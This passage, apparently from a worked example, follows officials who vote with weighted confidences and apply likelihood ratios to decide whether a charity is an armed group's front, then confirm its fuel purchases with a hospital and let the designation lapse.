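Three officials read the exchange and vote separately. Two decide the charity is probably not a front, with confidences of 80 and 60. The third thinks it is, with a confidence of 70, because of the missing invoices. The weighted vote is 140 to 70 against designation, which fits the evidence. The probability that the charity is a front is about 3.5% if the message is now given no weight, the van's location is 1.2 times as common among fronts as among other charities, and the payments are 1.5 times as common.

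Another official phones the hospital to confirm where it buys its fuel, because an armed group could have forged the charity's invoices. The hospital confirms the supplier, and the designation lapses. An auditor asks the charity about the remaining $11,000, which can be done without freezing its accounts. The agency then searches its other files for the fuel company's name and finds four more organisations that the system had flagged for buying diesel there.
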